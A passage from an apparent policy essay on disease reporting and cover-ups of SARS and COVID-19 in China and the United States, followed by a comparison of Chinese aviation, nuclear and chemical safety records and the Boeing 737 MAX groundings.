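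Jiang's letter was one of several causes of this reversal. On April 2 the WHO had advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its history, and foreign newspapers were attacking the cover-up. But the letter gave the WHO specific allegations to raise with Chinese leaders, and according to TIME, other Beijing doctors then came forward anonymously to support it. As with Chernobyl, foreigners publicized information that the domestic press could not.

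Once the national leadership gave the order, the state moved quickly. Inspection teams went to 26 provinces to look for unreported cases, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Local governments sealed off villages, apartment blocks and university campuses, and set up roadside checkpoints to take temperatures. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by May 7. Central and local government together set aside 9 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, and patients received free treatment.

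Mainland China had 5,327 cases and 349 deaths in the WHO's final count, out of 8,096 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) reports 2,521 cases and 193 deaths in Beijing alone.

| Place | Cases | Deaths | First patient fell ill | Last patient fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | November 16, 2002 | June 3, 2003 |
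| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | February 15, 2003 | May 31, 2003 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | February 25, 2003 | June 15, 2003 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | February 23, 2003 | June 12, 2003 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | February 25, 2003 | May 5, 2003 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 | February 23, 2003 | April 14, 2003 |

Canada and Taiwan, both democracies, stopped SARS at about the same time as China with a smaller mobilisation, though they had far fewer patients. Vietnam, a one-party state like China, was the first to stop it. Its government accepted the WHO's help in early March, and most of its infections could be traced to one hospital.

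The mainland figures may be unreliable. Only 7 percent of reported patients there died, compared with 17 percent in Hong Kong and Canada. The mainland's patients may have been younger, or doctors may have counted people with other illnesses as SARS cases, but some deaths may also have gone unrecorded. Huang notes in a chapter for the Institute of Medicine that the reported numbers fell after April 17, when senior leaders demanded fewer cases.

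In *Prisoner of Conscience*, Jakes recalls that Jiang was confident his military rank, long party membership and patriotism would protect him. The authorities did not arrest him in 2003. The next year he denounced the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and military and party officials apparently took him and his wife into custody, according to an abstract of TIME's *The Perils of Candor* (2004). He later spent time under house arrest. When he died in March 2023, aged 91, censors blocked both the news and his name, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese SARS whistleblower Jiang Yanyong dies at 91*.

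Sacha Pfeiffer, the radio host who introduced Feng's report, said the SARS letter was the reason the state kept Jiang under surveillance until his death. The timing of his detention points more to his statement about Tiananmen. Either way, other doctors could see that exposing the cover-up had not given him lasting protection.

### Reporting directly to Beijing

Before 2004, reports of infectious disease went from the county to the city, then the province, then the ministry. Until the mid-1980s this took 30 to 40 days by post, according to the medical study *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later made reporting faster, but each level still passed monthly totals to the one above. An official worried about promotion could therefore delay or reduce a figure before anyone in Beijing saw it.

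The new reporting system officially began on January 1, 2004. *Centralization vs Decentralization in Covid-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2022) describes how it works. Doctors cannot enter reports themselves, so a doctor who finds a case tells the hospital's public health department. Staff there file an electronic report in a national database that China CDC manages. The system automatically alerts the district or county disease control centre, and health authorities up to the ministry can see the same entry, so the central government no longer has to wait for a city or province to pass the figure on. For SARS and a few other especially dangerous diseases, the hospital must report within two hours of diagnosis, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*.

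The news site TerraDaily reported in April 2004 that the network should cut the time it took the government to learn of a case from five days to 1.4. By the end of 2006 it had 50,000 reporting points, at a cost of about $100 million. In *China Information System for Disease Control and Prevention (CISDCP)*, Wang, Wang and colleagues count 236 cases in 2005 and 2006 of lung disease that doctors could not at first identify, of which 21 proved to be avian flu and 5 pneumonic plague. They ran the system, so they had an interest in its success, but they admitted that 29 percent of township hospitals and clinics still had to report their cases by telephone to another institution.

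The bypass worked only if the hospital filed a report. Lv and colleagues point out that China CDC could advise hospitals but not give them orders. The law punished officials for concealing an epidemic, but it set no penalty for failing to use the network. Local health officials still depended on local leaders for their careers, and those leaders could pressure a hospital to keep a case out of the database, as health authorities in Wuhan appear to have done when COVID-19 emerged.

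The reform also improved reporting to higher authorities much more than disclosure to the public. Emergency regulations of May 2003 required officials to report outbreaks truthfully but gave citizens no right to the information. On the day the premier released the regulations, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. The police investigated 107 cases of such rumours spread by phone and on the internet.

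### The laboratory escape of 2004

Within four months of the system's launch, SARS escaped from a laboratory at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. A postgraduate student there fell ill on March 25. She infected a nurse in hospital and travelled home to Anhui province by train. Her mother, who looked after her, caught the disease and died. Doctors treating the nurse suspected pneumonia and then tuberculosis, and did not consider SARS until April 19, after the nurse's own mother and aunt had also developed fevers.

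Disclosure then took about a day. Liang and colleagues, several of them Beijing health officials, record that the nurse's hospital reported a positive test on April 21 and that the ministry informed the WHO on April 22. The authorities closed the institute on April 23 and quarantined 862 people. The outbreak made nine people ill and killed one.

Investigators concluded that researchers had probably caught the virus from material they believed to be harmless. Staff had treated the material with chemicals in a high-security laboratory, then used it in an ordinary one without testing whether the treatment had killed the virus. Blood tests showed that two other researchers, who had been ill in early February, had antibodies to SARS. Investigating those illnesses at the time would have warned the institute about seven weeks before the student fell ill. The institute belonged to China CDC, which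 ran the new reporting network. Diagnoses could reach Beijing through the network within hours, but nobody had recognised the February illnesses as SARS, so they were not reported.

On July 1 China CDC's director, Li Liming, and a deputy resigned, and the ministry removed three other officials. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, lists the agency's mistakes, including its failure to report its researchers' illness promptly. The government also promised new rules for laboratories and a new site for the agency away from residential areas. Investigators in Beijing found a likely cause, whereas the Soviet Energy Ministry had punished managers after the 1982 accident at Chernobyl without finding the cause.

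The Soviet Union hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for thirteen years. China had less to hide in 2004, because the institute was civilian and its research broke no treaty. The admission was also less embarrassing because researchers in Singapore and Taiwan had caught SARS in laboratories a few months earlier, although they had not infected anyone else. China's openness still had limits. In a July 2004 statement published by Infection Control Today, the WHO said it had not received all the detailed information about the Beijing escape.

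## The first months of COVID-19 in China and the United States

China's post-SARS reporting network had been running for almost sixteen years when another coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in Hubei province. In March 2019 Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would recur. That July more than 8,200 officials practised for an outbreak in an online exercise. Gao learned of the Wuhan outbreak on the evening of December 30, 2019, from messages in online chat groups. The United States had much more warning, since newspapers were covering the virus by the end of January 2020, but the federal government lost most of February because it could not test for it.

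### The doctors in Wuhan

Nobody knows when the first person fell ill. Published dates range from November 17 to December 8, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology by the US Congressional Research Service. On December 16, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient whose high fever did not respond to any drug. On December 24, the hospital sent fluid from another patient's lungs to a genomics company in Guangzhou, which called three days later to report a new coronavirus.

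That same day Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist at a different hospital, told her superiors about three members of one family with the same pneumonia. Most of the early patients had a connection with the Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals. At least two of the three family members had none, and sources disagree about the third. Zhang reasoned that relatives were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious.

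On December 30 Ai received a laboratory report that a patient had SARS. The patient actually had a new virus closely related to the one that causes SARS. Ai circled the word "SARS" in red and sent the page to colleagues. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, forwarded it to a private chat group of former classmates.

Punishment followed within days. On January 1 the police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia, and state television repeated the warning nationally. On January 2 a senior hospital official rebuked Ai and forbade her to discuss the cases even with her husband. The next day the police accused Li of making a false statement that had "severely disturbed social order" and made him sign a reprimand. Yu Changping, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, had also heard that medical staff were catching the disease. But he told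 a Chinese newspaper that the authorities' rules were clear, "so what could I say?" (The Japan Times, 2020, reprinted from the *New York Times*).

### How Wuhan bypassed the reporting network

Hospitals could use the network to report a disease that had no name yet. They could log a case as pneumonia of unknown cause when the patient did not respond to the usual treatment, and health officials reminded them every year to look out for such cases. Wuhan's hospitals did not do so. According to another *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, they also answered to local officials and had fallen into the habit of consulting them before reporting anything embarrassing. This may have done little harm most of the time, but in December it let city officials decide what was reported to Beijing.

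On the afternoon of December 30, the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission ordered hospitals to count the past week's unexplained pneumonia cases linked to the market and email the totals directly to the commission by 4 p.m. Local disease control offices had counted 25 cases by that day, but none was in the national database.

Somebody leaked the order within 12 minutes, and Gao saw it that evening. He called the head of Wuhan's disease control centre and learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold, according to political scientist Dali Yang's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020). Gao alerted the National Health Commission, the central health ministry, which sent a team of experts to Wuhan the next day.

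Hospitals finally entered some cases in the database on January 3. By then the city was narrowing the definition of a case. To be counted, a patient now needed a link to the market or close contact with another patient who had such a link, and city and provincial authorities had to confirm the diagnosis. That day a district official told the doctor who handled infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital that this was a special disease, to be reported only when superiors gave notice.

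The definition hid the most important fact about the disease. It counted only people connected with the market as patients, so the market would always appear to be the source, and closing it, as the authorities did on January 1, would appear to have ended the danger. Yang, whose book *Wuhan* (2024) reconstructs these weeks, does not attribute the definition to dishonesty alone. In Peaple's interview *Dali Yang* (2024), he says that SARS had jumped to people from animals, so the experts expected the same again. Some also feared that a wider definition, in the middle of the flu season, would give them too many people to test. The experts from Beijing relied on data from local investigators, which confirmed what they already believed.

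The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, judged Wuhan less harshly. In *COVID-19* (2021), the panel praised the clinicians' diligence and concluded that spread between people seemed likely, but not yet certain, by the end of December 2019. It cited two later studies that linked only 55 to 66 percent of the early confirmed cases to the market. The panel aimed not to assign blame, and it relied partly on governments' own submissions. Its interim report was more critical, concluding that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January 2020, as The Week reported.

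### What Beijing withheld

In February 2020 the Communist Party removed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, which put the blame on local officials. But the national authorities had known of the outbreak since the end of December and had also withheld information.

On January 3 the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or transfer them to designated institutions, and to publish nothing without approval. There was a case for moving dangerous samples to secure laboratories, as the Beijing escape of 2004 had shown, but the ban on publication is harder to defend. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced the virus's genome on January 2, and China CDC, according to a paper by its own scientists, did so on January 3, but neither published it at the time.

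Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, finished a third sequence of the virus's genome on January 5 and warned health officials in Beijing. On January 11 an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, telephoned Zhang to urge him to release it. Zhang agreed, and Holmes put the sequence online. China CDC and two other Chinese teams shared theirs later that day. Laboratories around the world could now design tests, which they could have done nine days earlier if the first Chinese institute to sequence the virus had released its result. On January 12 the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for unspecified "rectification".

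Wuhan's public case count followed the political calendar. The city reported 59 cases on January 5, then published no updates during its annual congress from January 6 to 10. On January 11 it cut the total to 41, partly because it now counted only patients it attributed to the coronavirus. The count stayed at 41 for almost all of the provincial congress that followed. Local officials also gave visiting experts from Beijing case numbers that left out the doctors and nurses who were falling ill in several hospitals the experts visited.

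A case in Thailand on January 13 alarmed Beijing. The next day the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials in a secret teleconference that they faced the most severe challenge since SARS, according to the Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). His ministry sent hospitals 63 pages of instructions that treated the disease as contagious, while maintaining that there was no clear proof it was. The public heard no such warning until January 20. The Associated Press calculated from later data that more than 3,000 people had caught the virus by then.

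Officials in other provinces helped to end the silence. Doctors in Shenzhen, Guangdong, found the virus in a family who had visited Wuhan but not the market, and then in a relative who had never been to Wuhan. Experts in Guangdong and Zhejiang, which are richer and more influential than Hubei, pressed Ma to look again. He sent a team that included Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for helping to expose SARS. On the train to Wuhan, Zhong drafted his conclusion that the virus spread between people. At a meeting with Hubei's governor, another member of the team told officials that this was their last chance to tell the truth. One official admitted that 15 medical workers at one hospital were probably infected.

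The physician Zhong Nanshan announced on television on January 20, 2020, that the virus was spreading between people. At 2 a.m. on January 23, Wuhan told residents not to leave the city and announced that its transport links would close at 10 a.m. The mayor later estimated that five million people had already left, many of them for the Lunar New Year holiday.

### What earlier action might have saved

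Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, modelled the effect of the delay. They divided each city's population into people who could still catch the virus, were incubating it, could pass it on, or had recovered or been isolated. They used phone location data from the Chinese company Baidu to model movement between cities. The model estimated about 114,000 infections in mainland China by the end of February. It also estimated that starting the same measures one week earlier would have reduced cases by 66 percent, two weeks earlier by 86 percent, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent.

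These percentages assume that the measures would have been just as effective at finding patients and reducing contact between people if they had begun earlier. Three weeks before the lockdown was January 2, when Wuhan had publicly reported 27 cases, and it is hard to imagine any government sealing off a city of 11 million on that evidence. One week before was January 16, two days after Ma's secret teleconference, so the 66 percent figure is the fairest measure of the harm the silence did in China. The model does not show whether earlier action would have prevented a pandemic, since an infected traveller had reached Thailand by January 8. Yang argues that simply telling people the new virus was similar to SARS would also have helped, because those who remembered SARS would have put on masks.

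The lockdown itself worked. Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February without its restrictions. In another model, described in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, five more days of delay tripled the epidemic's size.

### February in the United States

The United States had recently given up one source of early information. American doctors had worked inside China CDC under a partnership that dated from SARS. The Trump administration withdrew the last of them in July 2019, during its trade war with China, and later closed a separate office in Beijing. A White House spokesman argued that even a hundred staff would have made no difference, because the Communist Party was determined to withhold information from them. He may have underrated personal contacts. By January 8, 2020, Gao, the head of China CDC, had privately told his American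 counterpart, Robert Redfield, that the virus spread between people, according to two people familiar with Redfield's account of the call.

By late January, Chinese secrecy could no longer explain American inaction. The United States confirmed its first case on January 21. A week later two former federal health officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* headlined "Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic". President Donald Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China from entering the country, starting on February 2. The ban may have gained some time, but the United States could not use that time without a way to find the infected people already in the country.

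The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Many laboratories soon found that the kits gave positive results for samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later traced the false positives to contamination and a design flaw in one component. According to an internal review that NPR reported that November, the CDC had sent out the kits even though a final quality check suggested they could fail a third of the time. Officials did not let laboratories use the kits without the faulty component until February 26. By the end of the month, the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, while South Korea, which had found its first case a day before the United States, had tested tens of thousands.

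Federal rules delayed alternative tests. Hospital laboratories can normally use tests they develop themselves, but after the government declared an emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required them to apply for authorisation first. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington in Seattle, emailed an application in February and learned that the agency also wanted a copy by post. The FDA relaxed the requirement on February 29.

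Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist at the same university, led a team that had been collecting nasal swabs around Seattle for a flu study. The team asked to test the swabs for the new virus, but officials refused because the volunteers had not agreed to such a test and the research laboratory was not certified to report results to patients. Both rules protect patients in ordinary times. On February 25 the team began testing without permission and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled. Genetic analysis suggested that the virus had been spreading in the area for weeks, but federal officials told Chu to stop testing.

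The CDC, like Wuhan, had at first limited testing too narrowly. It accepted only people with symptoms who had recently been in China or near a known patient, so it could not detect spread among everyone else. A Californian who had neither link waited days for a test and on February 26 became the first known American case of unexplained local spread. Tests on stored tissue later showed that another Californian had died of the virus on February 6, more than three weeks before the country announced its first death.

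On February 7, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. But on February 26 he publicly predicted that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero". On March 19 he told Woodward that he "wanted to always play it down" because he did not want to create a panic. Woodward did not publish the conversations until September, so a free press did not guarantee prompt disclosure either.

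A president could not silence the whole government, however. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, told reporters that the virus would certainly spread in the United States and that disruption to daily life might be severe. Share prices fell and Trump was reportedly furious. The next day he put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and Pence's office began vetting officials' public statements. Messonnier largely disappeared from the briefings, but she kept her job and her warning was already public. Chu told her story to the *New York Times* within two weeks, and the police did not question her. In February the American public heard both the facts and White House reassurances that contradicted them.

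Most states closed schools and businesses only in the second half of March. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that starting restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths reported by early May. Like Lai's model, theirs assumes that people would have complied equally well before seeing the hospitals fill.

Many other governments also waited. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" for most of the world. Its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), notes that the United States had ranked first in a global index of epidemic readiness, and that such rankings were unrelated to how well countries contained the virus.

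### Taiwan's head start

Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people, began acting on December 31, when a health official noticed the leaked Wuhan messages on a local internet forum. Inspectors boarded flights from Wuhan that day to check the passengers. Taiwan also emailed the WHO, and has since presented the email as a warning that the disease was contagious. The text is more ambiguous. Taiwan wrote that the patients were in isolation, from which a specialist might infer contagion, but it also passed on the Chinese view that the disease was not SARS and asked for information.

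In mid-January two Taiwanese experts visited Wuhan, where a Chinese official told them that limited spread between people "cannot be excluded". One of the experts took this to mean it was certainly happening. The WHO had heard similar hints, yet on January 14 it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of such spread.

Taiwan opened a central command centre on January 20, a day before its first case. It banned the export of face masks, rationed them at home, and linked travel records to its health insurance database so doctors could see where a patient had been. It recorded seven deaths in 2020 without a national lockdown. Taiwan had advantages that few democracies share. It is an island, it had experience with SARS, and it had learned not to rely on Beijing's assurances. The virus spread widely there in 2022, and Taiwan had confirmed about 15,000 deaths by the end of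 that year, but by then most people had been able to get vaccinated.

### Counting the dead

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They are a better measure than official COVID-19 deaths because they do not depend on how many people a country tests or how doctors fill in death certificates. Eugenio Paglino and colleagues estimated about 1.2 million excess deaths from natural causes in the United States between March 2020 and August 2022, or roughly 360 per 100,000 people.

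China had reported only 4,791 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The count probably missed deaths in Wuhan, where many people died before they could get a test. But the national total was not wildly wrong, since the WHO estimated that China had close to zero excess deaths across 2020 and 2021. The government suppressed the virus for almost three years with mass testing, quarantine and repeated lockdowns. The 2022 lockdown in Shanghai confined most of the city's 25 million people to their homes for about two months.

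That December, after protests in several cities and with a more contagious variant already spreading, the government abandoned most of the controls within days. About a third of people over 80 had not had two doses of a vaccine. For several weeks officials counted only deaths from respiratory failure as COVID-19 deaths, and reported a handful. In mid-January 2023 they announced about 60,000 deaths in hospitals. Zhejiang province published figures showing over 70 percent more cremations in the first quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, but soon removed them.

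Because data were missing, Hong Xiao and colleagues counted the obituaries that three Chinese universities published for their staff, then used internet searches for terms such as "funeral parlour" to extend the pattern to the rest of the country. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. That estimate is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, a little over a third of the American rate, though the top of the range would come close to it. China therefore probably lost fewer people for its size than the United States, even after the disastrous end of its controls. It could have lost far fewer if it had used the time it gained to vaccinate the old. Americans can measure their own toll far more precisely because their government publishes detailed death records.

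### What the two governments changed

China was slow to rewrite its outbreak laws. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, describes a revised infectious disease law that took effect in September 2025. It lets officials impose the strictest controls before the cause of an outbreak is known, and it forbids concealment and interference with reports. A second law, on public health emergencies, has been in force since November 2025. Hospitals must report unusual signals such as a rush of patients to fever clinics, and the government has offered rewards to whoever first reports a major outbreak. Yang expects China to do better next time, but cautions that disease control still answers to party leaders, so bad news may still damage the career of whoever reports it.

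The United States never set up an independent national commission like the one that investigated Three Mile Island. A group of experts who had prepared to support such a commission published their findings as a book in 2023. In 2022, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that the agency had made serious public mistakes, from testing to communication, and began to reorganise it.

### The dispute over the virus's origin

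The virus may have passed to people from a bat, directly or through another animal, or someone may have caught it during laboratory research. Both have happened with the SARS coronavirus, which came from animals in 2002 and escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

Those who favour an animal origin point out that many of the earliest known patients lived near the Huanan market, including patients with no known link to it. Scientists who swabbed the market found traces of the virus concentrated in the part that sold live animals, and some of those swabs also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. But officials had used a narrow case definition and looked for cases by asking about the market, which may have distorted the map of early cases. Nobody is known to have tested the live animals on sale before the market closed, and nobody has found an infected animal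 in the trade that supplied it. Yang notes that Gao and his team now think the virus may have jumped from animals to people elsewhere.

People who think the pandemic began with a laboratory accident point first to the outbreak's location. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, and the closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live in caves more than 1,000 kilometres away. The institute's scientists did some of this research under moderate safety precautions. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an American-led proposal to give bat coronaviruses a feature that helps the COVID-19 virus enter human cells. The virus's closest known relatives lack this feature, although similar ones have evolved naturally in more distant coronaviruses. An American defence agency rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone carried out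 the proposed work. Nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, or an ancestor close enough to have produced it, before the outbreak, and its scientists deny that it did.

In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a WHO advisory group known as SAGO published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. The report concluded that most of the available evidence supports an animal origin, but that the group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of SAGO's 27 original members repeated that judgement. Of the other four, one had resigned and three had asked to have their names taken off the report.

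WHO (2025) confirmed that the group had not received much of the information it needed. China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, which might show when the virus began to spread and whether it entered the population more than once. It also had not provided full details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, which investigators would need to trace an infection back to a farm. The group also lacked records of the research and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories, which are needed to establish or rule out an accident there. China says that it has shared what it has and that the search should move to other countries. Other governments have also withheld intelligence reports that the WHO requested.

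The US government now treats the origin of COVID-19 as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as the truth, although the CIA adopted that view in January 2025 with low confidence. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson 2026) reports that the debate intensified again in July 2026 after the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease specialist. The diaries can show what an American official thought at the time, but any surviving laboratory and market records that might settle the question are in China.

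## Aviation, nuclear power and coal mining in China

The Chinese government mishandled the first reports of both SARS and COVID-19. Over the same decades, it made flying in China about as safe as in the United States, ran a growing fleet of nuclear reactors without a serious accident, and reduced annual coal mining deaths by thousands. This record is the strongest evidence against the view that one-party states cannot manage dangerous technology.

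### The record in the air and at the reactors

In the early 1990s Chinese airlines were dangerous. Crashes at Nanjing and Guilin killed about 250 people within four months of 1992. In June 1994 an airliner broke up near Xi'an because maintenance staff had connected two autopilot channels the wrong way round. All 160 people on board died. Fatal crashes continued in the 2000s, but after one at Yichun in August 2010 Chinese airlines flew for more than eleven years without another. American passenger airlines had a similar run from February 2009 to January 2025, though two accidents in that period killed one passenger each. Jeffrey Ding told AI2050 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed to China as a model when it was helping India improve its air safety.

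Chinese airlines make millions of flights a year, so eleven years without a crash is good evidence of safety. Nuclear power is harder to judge. The government reports that none of China's power reactors has had an event above level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs to 7. By 2025 they had run for roughly 700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that average rate, any country would have about a 90% chance of completing 700 reactor-years without a major accident.

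Specialists therefore rely on indicators that vary from year to year, such as unplanned shutdowns, workers' radiation doses and the readiness of backup safety systems. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) combines such indicators into an index with a maximum score of 100, and Chinese companies often announce that their reactors have reached it, helped by the fact that most of these reactors are less than fifteen years old. Ding and Dennis Li, who studied China's safety record across several industries, add that its nuclear performance looks less impressive against standards that tighten each year.

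Ding and Li contrast aviation and nuclear power with chemicals, where China has done much worse. In August 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing. The company that ran the warehouse had illegally stored huge quantities of hazardous chemicals close to apartment blocks. One of its main owners, the son of a former port police chief, had hidden his stake by putting it in another person's name. In March 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people, a year after national inspectors listed 13 safety problems there. The same party governed all these industries, so one-party rule alone cannot explain why some became safe and others did not.

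### Companies with a shared reputation

Ding and Li attribute the difference largely to international industry associations. An accident at one airline or nuclear operator hurts the reputation of others abroad, much as Three Mile Island hurt American power companies as a group, so good operators have a selfish reason to help bad ones. A fire at a chemical plant does less damage to chemical companies elsewhere, because the public could not name most of them.

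Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, and modelled it on the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station is a member. About every four years, a team of engineers from other members visits each station, watches the staff at work and tells the managers what the station is doing badly. Members also share incident reports and performance data in confidence. The visits give Chinese operators criticism from people whose careers do not depend on the Communist Party.

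Other explanations fit the same facts. China bought most of its airliners from Boeing and Airbus and its first large reactors from France, and these came with proven designs and foreign training. A few big state companies run its reactors and most of its flights, while it has tens of thousands of chemical plants, many of them small. National leaders also watch aviation and nuclear power more closely than chemical production. These advantages make it hard to tell how much the associations contributed. The associations are also secretive, which makes them hard to study, as Ding acknowledges.

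That secrecy also leaves the public dependent on what the government chooses to release. The government's 2019 white paper *Nuclear Safety in China* describes the prompt release of information on incidents and accidents as established practice. In 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that had helped to build the Taishan plant in Guangdong, had written to the US government about a build-up of radioactive gas in one of the plant's reactors. Framatome accused the Chinese regulator of raising the permitted limits to keep the plant running. The Chinese authorities denied this, but confirmed that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. In July the French power company EDF, which owned 30 percent of the plant, said that it would have shut such a reactor down in France. The Chinese operator shut the Taishan reactor down eight days later. The damage was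 minor and harmed nobody, but it became public through CNN's report on a foreign company's letter.

China has been quick to act on warnings from other countries. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, its nuclear industry was preparing to expand rapidly, and some experts thought it could reach 100 gigawatts by 2020. On March 16, five days after the tsunami, the State Council, China's cabinet, stopped approving new plants until it had new safety rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). The cabinet could stop a whole industry's expansion at a single meeting, and the pause lasted until October 2012. In the United States, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, over the objection of its chairman, who wanted a binding commitment to make changes prompted by Fukushima. The majority's decision was defensible because the reactors were of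 a newer type designed to cool themselves without outside power.

### Punishing people who keep quiet

The American system for reporting aviation incidents grew out of the 1974 crash on a Virginia mountaintop, which a warning from another airline could have prevented. Since 1976 pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. Pilots who report within ten days normally escape a penalty for an unintended violation, as long as it did not lead to an accident. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

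Chinese aviation staff also feared the consequences of speaking up, and Ding considers this fear one of the main obstacles to safer flying there. Based on some initial interviews, he told AI2050 that China overcame it by increasing the punishment for failing to report, so that staff had more to fear from staying silent. In Ding's view, the two countries developed equally rigorous reporting in different ways.

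The threat works in aviation because incidents are hard to hide. Controllers follow each flight on radar, and since the late 1990s the Chinese regulator has required airliners to carry recorders that airlines can read after any flight. A pilot who doesn't report a hard landing must expect someone to find it in the data. By contrast, when Wuhan's hospitals left cases out of the national database in December 2019, the central government had no instrument that could reveal the omission.

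Punishing people for not reporting also works only for events that a rule can define in advance, such as a pilot's hard landing. A regulator can hardly fine an engineer for not mentioning a worry. Bert Dunn's warning after the harmless Davis-Besse incident was a judgement about what might happen next time. People volunteer such judgements when they expect someone to listen and do not expect to suffer for it. China has therefore reduced the authoritarian information problem where machines keep an independent record, but has not solved it elsewhere. Its reports also go to the regulator, which decides what the public hears.

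Protecting people who report hazards does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had already come dangerously close at the same airport 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

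On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The next morning the Civil Aviation Administration of China gave Chinese airlines until 6 p.m. to stop flying the model, of which they had nearly 100. It pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. On March 12 the US Federal Aviation Administration said that it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. By the time it reversed itself on March 13, most other countries had followed China.

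Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed it down, and it could do this repeatedly. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not overcome the commands of a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals.

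A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and counter a faulty MCAS activation within four seconds. In 2012 one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful but did not tell key FAA officials. The FAA had delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing employees, some of whom felt pressure from their managers.

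The committee's most damaging evidence was an FAA estimate from December 2018, between the two crashes, that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. This was regulatory capture in a democracy with a free press, and American newspapers had already reported in November 2018 that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS.

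China was right to ground the MAX in March, but the decision is weaker evidence of good detection than it first appears. The CAAC had access to the same news reports as other regulators, and it had let the plane fly for more than four months after the first crash. The grounding also did less harm to China than to the United States, because Boeing is an American company and the two governments were in a trade war. China's state-owned manufacturer Comac was developing a rival airliner, the C919. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023, two years after American ones.

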